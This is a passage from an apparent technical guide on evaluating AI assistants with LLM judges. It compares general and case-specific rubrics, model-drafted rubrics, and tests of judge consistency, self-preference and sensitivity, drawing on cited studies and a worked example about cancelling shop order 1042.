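*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024), an early study, gave judges increasingly detailed instructions for scoring texts from eight human-rated collections, including news summaries, stories and solutions to reasoning problems. With the generic prompt, judges scored quality from 1 to 5. The next prompt named a criterion, such as coherence. The full rubric also defined the criterion, and defined each score where the original guidelines had done so. The table shows the correlation with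 human ratings for four of the judges.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

Murugadoss and colleagues report an overall gain of at most 4% from detailed rubrics. GPT-4 Turbo did better when the prompt named the quality to rate, but adding definitions did not help further. The small Llama model gained more, while Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the quality's name alone.

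These rubrics were detailed but not specific to any case. For the logic of a story, for example, a score of 1 meant that the story was full of absurd things, and a 5 meant that it completely agreed with common sense. These descriptions applied to every story and contained no facts about any of them, so they gave little new information to a judge that could already apply the word "logical". The study is therefore weak evidence against specific criteria, which it didn't test. Its judges are also long out of date, and such definitions probably help current models even less.

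Adding examples to a rubric can improve a judge more than adding definitions. Huynh and colleagues added three sample essays (one good, one average and one poor) and some context to the rubric for the argumentative essays. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters improved on all five qualities, and its tau on word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554. But Llama's agreement fell on three of them, including word choice, where its tau dropped from 0.547 to 0.507. A team that changes its judge model should therefore test its examples again.

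In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested yes-or-no checklists written for individual questions. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six styles, and eight judge models used them to choose the better answer in 885 pairs and to rate 250 answers from 1 to 5.

Six of the eight judges were least accurate at choosing between answers when they had no checklist. None did worst without a checklist when rating answers, so a poorly chosen checklist could be worse than none. The researchers also tried using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist style when choosing between answers, but in none when rating them.

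One of the styles put the expected answer into the checklist. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, a judge using an ordinary item checked whether the response applied the power rule correctly, while a judge using the more specific style checked whether it reached 4x + 5. No style was best for every judge. Including the expected answer worked best for GPT-4o on both tasks, but worst for the smaller Gemma 2 9B when rating answers.

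The second task supports only limited conclusions because its human raters did not agree closely. Their scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier questions and 0.519 on the harder ones, so a checklist could improve a judge's verdicts without bringing them closer to the ratings. Furuhashi and colleagues also reviewed a sample of checklist items that had moved a small judge away from the human scores, and considered more than 85% of them usable.

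### Removing the rubric or the reference

In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a judge's prompt to see how much each contributed. The judge, GPT-5.2, scored texts from four writing tasks, with a separate evaluation prompt for each. The researchers then checked how often its scores favoured the same text in a pair as expert annotators did. Random guessing would match the experts 50% of the time.

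| Prompt | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Edit a draft | Write from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the rubric lowered agreement by 10 to 20 percentage points. Removing the reference text, usually a professional's own version of the piece, lowered it by 16 to 36 points and left the judge barely better than chance on writing from scratch. The reference was the most specific material in the prompt because it applied to only one case.

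This experiment shows that both parts were useful, but it didn't compare a general rubric with a specific one. The drop may also exaggerate the value of the reference, because Feng and colleagues designed the full prompt to include one. A prompt designed to work without a reference might have done better.

### Shared and specific criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, combines criteria for single cases with criteria that many cases share. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues describe its design in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), an evaluation of their own company's medical assistant. Each of the benchmark's 5,000 conversations has criteria that physicians wrote for it, and 3,671 also have at least one consensus criterion, a shared requirement. One example is that an emergency referral must appear early and clearly.

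Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or missing behaviour. The score for a conversation is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}\right)$$

In one example, a clinician describes a patient with hemophilia whose joint keeps bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. Ravichandran and colleagues graded their assistant's reply on four criteria:

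| Criterion | Available | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose for replacing the clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the score is 0. If the reply had begun by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. Advice to call for help suits many emergencies, so a team could reuse that criterion. The clotting-factor dose matters only for patients like this one, so a judge using a rubric of widely shared criteria would probably not notice its absence.

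*RubricRAG* compared four settings on HealthBench, from no rubric to criteria specific to each query. Several Qwen judges scored a physician's answer and a deliberately bad one. They identified the physician's answer most accurately with the query-specific criteria, but the 37 criteria that many queries share also worked better than no rubric. The judges often marked broader criteria as met by both answers, which produced ties.

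The design of the bad answers favoured specific criteria. A language model wrote each one to satisfy rubrics from other, randomly chosen questions, so it can be clear and well organized but cover the wrong points. A query-specific rubric helps a judge detect this kind of mistake. An assistant's real mistakes are usually more closely related to the question, so the advantage of specific criteria could be smaller in a product.

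In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments on 34 shared "consensus" criteria and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Which criterion they were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. When the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. Clearer test cases may therefore reduce disagreement more than clearer criteria would. The analysis covered only shared criteria, so it can't show whether physicians would agree more on specific ones.

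A rubric can also fall between general-purpose and task-specific. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped the specific criteria from HealthBench's health-data tasks into 29 reusable ones. For example, one criterion about preserving a patient's details and another about not inventing laboratory results both became a requirement to stay faithful to the evidence. A language model then selected the criteria relevant to each question, because applying all 29 added noise.

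Models trained with these reusable criteria did about as well as models trained with the original ones. That is encouraging for teams that can't write a rubric for every case, but the experiment used the criteria as training rewards. Mistakes on individual answers matter less in training because it averages over many answers. Yang and colleagues graded the finished models with specific criteria written by people instead.

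### Evidence from human graders

Education researchers distinguished general from task-specific rubrics before LLM judges existed. Huynh and colleagues take the distinction from Susan Brookhart's 2013 work on rubrics, which calls a rubric general if its descriptions can also be used for other tasks. Teachers can reuse a general essay rubric for the next assignment. A task-specific rubric, such as one that lists the arguments expected in a particular essay, gives more guidance on that task, but teachers have to rewrite it for the next one.

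That guidance should make graders more consistent. *ExecRubrics* (2026) recounts James Popham's 1997 warning that when criteria are vague, raters can interpret a rubric differently or rely on their overall impression. However, Borgohain and Mariathas read the research on rubric design as showing that specific wording reduces such differences only slightly. A criterion written for a single case can also still be vague. *ExecRubrics* gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which leaves each rater to decide how much certainty is too much.

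The benefit also depends on the rater. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wu and Quinn in which concrete examples and more specific instructions improved accuracy when raters lacked relevant knowledge. Llama 3 8B's larger gain from a full rubric fits this pattern, though Phi-3's loss doesn't. A support supervisor who handles cancellations every day might need only a short criterion, while a new employee or an LLM judge would need the shop's rules written out.

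### What specific rubrics cost

The work of writing instance-specific rubrics grows with the number of test cases. *Xpertbench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, averages 17 checkpoints per task, or roughly 23,000 in total. Most tasks have 15 to 40. For each task, a language model drafted a rubric from the prompt and an expert's reference answer. An expert then developed the criteria and weighted them, and at least one other expert reviewed every criterion and sent back any that needed revision. Senior experts also checked about 30% of the tasks.

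Experts then graded a sample answer for each rubric and explained their verdicts to show the judge how to apply it, and senior experts checked the results. Because of the labour involved, the researchers did this for only 245 of the tasks. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, reports that having three experts score 50 cases with finished rubrics cost about $221, or about $1.50 per expert per case. That price doesn't include writing the rubrics, which is probably the more expensive part.

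The shop's rubrics would be much shorter, but writing them would still take a lot of time. If the supervisor needed 15 minutes to set up a test case and write its criteria, 200 cases would take 50 hours. A change to the returns policy would mean checking the cases again for criteria that are now wrong. The cancellation criterion might take an afternoon to write and test, and it covers every cancellation.

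Scores from specific rubrics are also hard to compare across tasks. On *Xpertbench*, GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance and 42.84% in engineering and applied sciences. Experts wrote different checkpoints for each task and chose the weights without a common rule, so these scores don't show that the model is twice as good at finance. All 14 models scored lower in engineering than in any of the other four fields reported, which suggests that the engineering tasks or rubrics are harder. Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids this problem, so the shop should keep its test cases fixed when it compares versions of its assistant.

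### Choosing how specific to be

A criterion should be specific about anything the judge needs but can't be expected to know, such as the shop's 14-day return period. It should also mention anything the judge needs but might overlook, such as a patient's weight. Small judge models may need such details more often than large ones.

Extra detail in a rubric does little to improve the judge when the judge already has the information. If the prompt contains the returns policy, a criterion that repeats the whole policy will probably help less than one that names the rule to check. A capable judge also doesn't need a long definition of "polite" unless the shop uses the word in an unusual way.

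A specific criterion is harmful when it prescribes one way of reaching a good result. "Offers a return" would be better as "gives the customer an option that the shop's policy allows for a shipped order", with the current options listed in the judge's prompt. The judge can then accept a reply that suggests refusing the package at the door as soon as the shop adds that option to its policy, and the same criterion can cover every shipped order, not only order 1042. The judge has to do a little more work, but the supervisor no longer has to predict every good reply.

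A team can test for this problem by collecting good replies that differ from the one the rubric's author had in mind. Someone who hasn't seen the rubric should decide which replies are good, because a grader who follows it may reject the same valid answers as the judge. If the judge rejects several of the good replies, the criterion is too narrow, even if the judge agrees closely with the rubric's author.

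## Rubrics written by language models

Experts take a long time to write instance-specific rubrics, but a language model can draft them in minutes. The drafts usually look sensible, so the team needs a way to check whether they measure what the supervisor's own criteria would measure.

### What the model works from

The simplest method is to give a model the user's query and ask it for a list of criteria with points. *RubricRAG* tried this on 300 HealthBench queries with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The paper also tried adding 20 other queries with their physician-written rubrics as examples, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new query.

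In one query, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians' rubric had 14 criteria, some very concrete, such as advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. The draft rubric based on the query alone mentioned danger signs and transfer to a hospital but left out most of the practical detail. The draft based on similar queries was closer to the physicians' rubric, but it counted transfer twice by adding points for recommending it and deducting points for failing to.

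The query-only draft also assigns negative points to good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, in five of its ten criteria. A reply that met all ten would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a score of zero. Mistakes like this may explain why physicians' answers to the 300 queries averaged −0.035 under query-only drafts but 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. A team can catch such mistakes by scoring a few answers it knows to be good.

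A model can also draft a rubric from sample replies. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) collect replies from a strong model and a weak one, generate five drafts, and keep the draft whose criteria best separate the two models. A model then looks for gaps, for example by writing a reply that satisfies every criterion and having a reviewer list what the reply still lacks. Finally, their program deletes criteria that the weak model's replies pass clearly more often than the strong model's. The method works only if the strong model gives better answers to the query.

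### Comparing a draft with an expert's rubric

Researchers can check a draft rubric by measuring how much its meaning overlaps with an expert's. *RubricRAG* had a model rate the similarity of every pair of criteria from 0 to 9, kept the best match for each criterion, and combined the draft-to-expert and expert-to-draft results into an F1 score. Drafts written from the query alone scored 0.52, those written with random examples 0.55, and those written with similar examples 0.57. Such scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, F1 fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

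Two criteria can also overlap in meaning but differ in the detail that matters. "States the return period" is very similar to "says that returns are accepted for 14 days", but a reply that says 30 days passes only the first. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured this on three finance benchmarks. Five simpler methods covered between 47% and 95% of the experts' criteria when matching criteria only had to set the same requirement. When they also had to include the expert's expected value, the best of the five, which drafts criteria in a single model call, covered 33%, 33% and 46%. The researchers' own system, in which one model looks up each value in dated sources and another checks it, covered 61%, 41% and 81%, but takes more time and money than the simpler methods.

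Another check is to score the same answers with both rubrics and correlate the scores. *RubricRAG* did this with one physician-written answer per query and found Spearman correlations (which compare rankings, with 1 meaning the same order) of 0.33 to 0.55 across six methods. The correlation was 0.43 for rubrics drafted from the query alone, 0.47 for those drafted with random examples and 0.55 for the best version with similar examples. It was lowest, at 0.33, for a generator trained by reinforcement learning.

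Those correlations compare answers to different queries, so they show whether both rubrics give low scores on the same queries, but not whether they rank answers to the same query in the same order. The shop needs to know the latter when it compares two versions of its assistant. Tkachenko and colleagues tested this by ranking eight models' answers to each query. Over four benchmarks, the correlation with expert rubrics averaged 0.36 for a single draft and 0.43 after two rounds of their refinements. Even the refined rubrics often put the answers in a different order from the experts' rubrics.

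*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' choices with human preferences on 1,147 pairs of answers. It reports a 27% gap in accuracy between judges using their own rubrics and judges using rubrics written by people. The models handled explicit instructions well but often missed unstated requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers selected hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for LLM judges, fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with simple generated rubrics.

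### Editing answers to test a rubric

The October 2026 study *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* compares a draft rubric with an expert's by editing answers, which measures of overlap and correlation don't do. It edits an answer until the answer passes or fails one rubric, then measures how the score on the other rubric changes. If the draft is a good substitute for the expert's rubric, the two scores should move together.

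The researchers took 105 HealthBench queries, 15 from each of its seven themes, and had GPT-5.6-Terra answer them. Three models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus 5) each wrote a rubric for every query from the query alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers to pass every criterion in a generated rubric or to fail every one, with instructions to change as little as possible. It did the same with the physicians' rubrics. Another model then judged each edited answer on the rubric that the edit had not targeted.

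The result is the share of criteria that could have moved and did. For an edit towards passing, it is the net number of criteria newly met, divided by the number the original answer failed. For an edit towards failing, it is the net number newly failed, divided by the number the original met:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{net number of criteria that moved in the edit's direction}}{\text{number that could have moved in that direction}}$$

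For the customer who wants to cancel order 1042, the assistant's original reply is "Order 1042 has shipped, so I can't cancel it." The version edited to pass the model's draft is "I'm sorry, but order 1042 has shipped, so I can't cancel it. Can I help with anything else?" The version edited to fail it is "I can't cancel order 1042."

| Criterion | Original | Edited to pass the draft | Edited to fail the draft |
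|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: explains why it can't cancel | Met | Met | Not met |
| Draft: gives the order's status | Met | Met | Not met |
| Draft: apologizes | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Draft: offers further help | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Supervisor: says the order has shipped | Met | Met | Not met |
| Supervisor: doesn't claim it is cancelled | Met | Met | Met |
| Supervisor: offers a return | Not met | Not met | Not met |
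| Supervisor: gives the 14-day limit | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The original reply fails two of the supervisor's criteria, and the edit meant to make it pass fixes neither, so the transfer is 0% (0 of 2). It meets two others, and the edit meant to make it fail causes it to miss one of them, so the transfer is 50% (1 of 2).

The study found much the same asymmetry in the medical answers:

| Edit | Effect on the other rubric |
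|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Answers gained 11% of the physicians' criteria they had failed with Opus 5's rubrics, with no significant gain for the other two generators |
| Pass every physician's criterion | Answers gained significantly only on Qwen's rubrics |
| Fail every generated criterion | Answers lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met |
| Fail every physician's criterion | Answers lost 40% to 65% of the generated criteria they had met |

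The standard measures of overlap and correlation did not reveal this. On the same queries, all three generators scored in the middle of the scale, between 0.3 and 0.75.

This is probably because a capable model already does the obvious things, which are what the two rubrics share. The researchers also edited answers for one criterion at a time. When they fixed a failed generated criterion, the answer's results on the physicians' criteria stayed the same in 82% to 87% of cases. When they made an answer fail a generated criterion it had met, those results stayed the same in only 47% to 57% of cases. The criteria an answer still fails tend to appear in only one rubric, like the apology in the shop example.

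Part of the asymmetry may come from the edits shortening the answers. Making an answer fail a whole rubric cut it to between 42% and 62% of its original length, and deleting half of an answer will lower its score on almost any rubric. But the edits for single criteria left answers at 92% of their length and showed a similar pattern, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The pattern didn't hold for answers from two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

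Low transfer doesn't prove that the generated criteria are worthless, either, since the expert's rubric may be incomplete. Lee and colleagues had three financial analysts blindly compare expert and generated rubrics for 45 queries, and each analyst preferred the generated ones overall. The analysts worked in-house, and the generated rubrics came from the elaborate system with researched values, so the result is weak evidence about quick drafts. Still, it suggests that a generated rubric isn't always wrong when it disagrees with an expert's.

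### Monitoring and optimization

These results are fairly encouraging for monitoring. If the shop runs a fixed set of test cases after every change to its assistant, and the pass rate on generated rubrics falls sharply across many criteria, the replies have probably got worse by the supervisor's standards too. A drop on one or two criteria is much weaker evidence, because about half of the single failures in the study made no difference to the physicians' scores.

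A rising score is harder to trust. Suppose the team rewrites the assistant's instructions until its replies pass the draft rubric for order 1042. Customers would get an apology and an offer of further help, but still no instructions for returning the parcel. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), optimizing against a generated rubric can go wrong because the rubric omits an essential criterion, so an error goes unchecked, or because a criterion is worded so loosely that a wrong answer passes.

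Training results are more favourable. Tkachenko and colleagues used their generated rubrics as rewards to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench queries. On 500 other queries, its score on the physicians' rubrics was 20.5% higher than before training. The editing study tested something different, which may explain its less favourable result. A small model probably fails many of the basic criteria that both kinds of rubric contain, so it has more to gain from them than GPT-5.6-Terra does. The rubrics also went through two rounds of refinement, and the model that wrote them had seen physicians' answers to the same queries. A team with a weak assistant might therefore gain from optimizing against generated rubrics at first, then less as the assistant improves. The team should measure the gain on human-written criteria that were not used in the optimization.

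### What human editing changes

Correcting a model's draft takes an expert less time than writing a rubric from scratch. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested this at Google on patches, which are proposed code changes that fix a bug. For each of 50 bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from the bug report and the known fix. Developers then reviewed the drafts and changed 44 of them, usually by deleting something. They removed unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, from 31 drafts and corrected factual errors in nine.

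Ten drafts followed the known fix too closely. For example, if that fix sets a missing default value in one place, a judge using such a draft could reject a patch that sets it correctly elsewhere. The researchers measured the effect with 115 patches that had already passed the automated test for their bug. Three people judged each patch and settled their disagreements by discussion, and an LLM judge graded the patches with each version of the rubric.

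| | Unedited drafts | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with human verdicts, all 115 patches | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Kappa, 81 patches on which people agreed at once | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Share of valid patches accepted, all 115 | 66% | 93% |

Of the 44 valid patches, the judge rejected 15 with the unedited drafts and three with the edited rubrics. But editing didn't help it reject the 71 invalid patches. The published rates imply that it accepted about 19 of them before the edits and 22 after. The unedited drafts were also no more useful than the known fix they came from, since a judge given the fix and no rubric reached a kappa of 0.39.

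The human raters used the edited rubrics to reach their verdicts, which favours those rubrics in the comparison. But sharing a rubric makes people more consistent. In an earlier trial with 52 patches, three developers who each wrote their own rubric agreed with a kappa of 0.31, while three new raters who shared the finished rubrics reached 0.66.

Developers added something to only three of the 50 drafts. The drafts may have been fairly complete, because the model had the known fix to work from, but a missing criterion is also harder to notice than a wrong one. Before reading the model's draft, the shop's supervisor could write down the two or three things a good reply must do, to reduce the risk of overlooking an omission.

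### A tool that chooses the evaluator

Some tools now automate the choice of what to measure as well as the wording. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes an Anthropic tool that builds evaluators inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. He and Isaac Flath tried it on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. It found real problems with formatting, voice calls and transferring callers to staff, and Husain calls it the best tool he has seen for finding issues in a single pass.

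However, the tool proposed several possible failures and prompted the two men to pick one before they had read any conversations. They chose the recommended option, the rules for transferring a call, because they expected most users to do the same. Without error analysis, they could not know how often callers met this problem or whether other problems did more harm. Later the tool showed them totals of its labels and prompted them to say whether they would have scored any case differently, but it didn't show them the conversations they needed to answer.

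The finished evaluator combined four checks: whether the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once, whether it transferred the call immediately after the caller agreed, whether it then stayed silent, and whether it avoided describing its own tools aloud. A call passed only if it passed all four. Husain thought that only the confirmation check needed an LLM judge and that ordinary code could handle the other three. A combined verdict can also hide a change in the assistant's behavior. If an update stopped the assistant from asking for confirmation twice but made it talk during transfers, the pass rate might not move.

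Husain has a stake in the comparison because he and Shankar publish their own evaluation instructions for coding agents. The comparison was also a single trial on one product. He recommends holding off for now. The tool's developer has told Husain he will update it in response, so some of these faults may be fixed.

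## Testing a judge for consistency and sensitivity

A team has to test its judge whether a person or a model wrote the rubric. Many tests need few or no human labels. To test consistency, the team can rerun the judge on the same reply, reword the reply, or switch to another judge model, and see whether the verdict stays the same. To test sensitivity, it can change a fact that matters and see whether the verdict changes. Most research on judges covers consistency, but a consistent judge can still miss the failures it should catch.

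### Changes that should not matter

The simplest test is to run the judge several times on the same items. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. They also switch off caching, because otherwise the software may return a stored verdict and make the judge look perfectly consistent. Earlier studies they cite found that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% at a temperature of one.

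The items should include hard cases, because if the shop reruns only the obvious cancellations, it will overestimate how stable its judge is. Across 16 judges, average repeat reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and lower, at 0.911, on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

A judge that compares two answers should see each pair in both orders. In the same tests, the median judge changed its choice after a swap in 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Such changes can cancel out across many pairs, so the researchers also measured overall position bias, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4 had more bias (0.083) than the older GPT-4o (0.045), although the researchers had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning. A team can remove most of this bias by running both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie. The shop's cancellation judge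 grades one reply at a time, so it can't have this bias.

Early LLM judges were known for favouring long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this in 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. But they used a single comparison prompt, and a correlation across ordinary answers doesn't show what happens when only the length changes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, and some judges still gave the answers high scores. The shop could run the same check by giving its judge each reply with another customer's question. If the helpfulness scores barely fall, the judge is not comparing the reply with the question.

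Length also affects the benchmarks that developers use to choose a judge. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues trained a program to read only surface features such as length and punctuation. It picked the answer people had preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs. In RewardBench, another benchmark, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge can therefore get part of its agreement score on these benchmarks without assessing quality.

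Changing the judge model can shift scores more than changing the product does. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used five judges to score two small models they had trained to coach dental hygiene students. For one of these models, the average correctness score ranged from 0.73 with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge to 0.95 with Granite-4.2-30B. With any one judge, the two coaching models' scores differed by at most 0.036. If the shop switches judges, it should therefore rescore some old conversations with the new judge before comparing months. Providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, so regrading a fixed set of replies from time to time is also worthwhile.

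### Self-preference

Judges also tend to favour answers that they wrote themselves. Ansari and colleagues measured this with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written which. For each answer, the researchers calculated

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

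The self-preference score is the average rank the other judges give an answer minus the rank its own model gives it, so an answer they put fifth on average and its own model puts fourth scores +1. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model does not score higher just because it writes well. The average score was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the rubric, and revealing the models' names reduced it slightly. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

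Precise criteria don't eliminate a judge's bias toward its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On a coding benchmark, eight of 12 judges wrongly passed their own failures significantly more often. GPT-5's rate was about 20 times as high for its own failures, partly because it was right in 97% of its verdicts and so probably made very few such mistakes with other models' code. On an instruction-following benchmark, most of the differences were small and could be due to chance.

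Some self-preference probably comes from repeated mistakes. A model that overlooks a bug while writing code is likely to overlook it again while grading. But Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to recognize its own outputs, and that it was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. Four of the 12 judges on HealthBench graded their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models, so a team can't know which way a judge is biased without testing it.

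Ansari and colleagues cite a study of a related bias, in which LLM judges favoured AI-written clinical answers over human-written ones. The cause appeared to be the answers' length and wording more than the judges' ability to identify the author. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. A judge that favours AI-written text could hide such a gap from a company assessing whether a model's drafts could replace those of its staff.

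The shop should not use GPT as the judge when comparing a GPT-based assistant with a Claude-based one. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy, but did not eliminate it.

### Invariance and construct sensitivity

All the tests so far check that a verdict stays the same, or nearly so, when it should. Chen and colleagues add the opposite test, in which a small edit changes the correct verdict and the judge's verdict should change with it. They measure two rates. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on an item and $J(x')$ its verdict after an edit, then

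$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(x')] \quad \text{for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(x')] \quad \text{for edits that change the correct verdict}$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ its construct sensitivity. The two rates come from separate sets of edits, so neither limits the other. A judge could keep its verdict after 95% of harmless edits and react to 10% of the meaningful ones, or to 90%, and repeating the harmless edits would never reveal which. The extreme cases show why a team needs both numbers:

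| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "pass" | 1 | 0 |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 |

An average would give the first two judges 0.5 each, although one never changes its verdict and the other always does. The last judge gets a perfect score because $S$ and $R$ measure whether a pass/fail verdict changed, not whether it was correct. A team using these measures should also check that verdicts change in the right direction.

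### Edits to scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In the claim "the method may improve performance in this basin", for example, changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope, and changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" makes the claim stronger. The test also included harmless edits, which changed the formatting, the tone or the order of clauses.

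If a model had decided which edits changed the correct verdict, the study would have tested models against a model's opinion. The researchers therefore gave that decision to people:

1. One model wrote the edits.
2. A model from another family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed.
3. Three people read all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported.
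4. Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences, which covered four domains.

The researchers kept an edit only if a majority of the three annotators saw its intended effect. They also dropped any type of edit on which the annotators' agreement was below 0.75. That left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

The human check removed both types of harmless edit that made sentences longer. The model had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which adds a claim. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. The measured $S$ therefore doesn't cover harmless edits that add length.

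Some judges also react to smaller differences than others, so they catch more of the meaningful edits but respond to more of the harmless ones. To compare judges fairly, the researchers asked for numerical grades and chose a cut-off for each judge that kept $S$ at 0.90 or higher. The table shows four of the seven judges and the average for all seven.

| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
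| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average of all seven | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdict. They reacted to 38% of the edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that strengthened one. They reacted least often, 21% of the time, to the removal of a hedge such as "may".

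Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge but the least repeatable, with an agreement of only 0.41 when it graded the same material again. Noise can't explain most of its sensitivity, because random changes in its verdicts would also have appeared after harmless edits, and only 8% of those changed its verdict.

The average of 0.319 applies to this kind of claim and these judges. All seven were small or inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better. Removing a "may" is also a subtler change than most of the failures a shop cares about. The study shows that a judge can have high invariance and low sensitivity, but the shop has to measure its own judge's sensitivity.

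### Testing the cancellation judge

Under the shop's criterion, the assistant may say that an order is cancelled only after the tool has reported success. The supervisor can take a conversation that passes and make one edit at a time:

| Version | Tool's result | Reply | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Success for order 1042 | Order 1042 is cancelled. | Pass |
| Reply reworded | Success for order 1042 | All done! Order 1042 is now cancelled. | Pass |
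| Result changed | Error for order 1042 | Order 1042 is cancelled. | Fail |
| Order number changed | Success for order 1024 | Order 1042 is cancelled. | Fail |

The rewording should not change the verdict, but changing the tool's result should reverse it. The last edit is a harder test because the tool succeeded, but with the wrong order.

Suppose the supervisor makes two copies of each of 40 passing conversations, one with the rewording and one with the changed result. The judge passes 38 of the reworded copies and fails 30 of the copies with an error. $S$ is therefore 0.95 and $R$ is 0.75, although with so few edits the true $R$ could plausibly be from 0.60 to 0.86. The ten missed errors are worth reading. If most of them occur early in a long trace, the team could move the tool's results closer to the reply in the judge's prompt.

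If the prompt leaves out the tool's result, $R$ will be zero apart from noise.

Someone who doesn't know which version is the original should confirm the correct verdicts, because a careless edit can change more than the supervisor intended. For example, "We're cancelling order 1042 now" might not count as saying that the order is cancelled.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric

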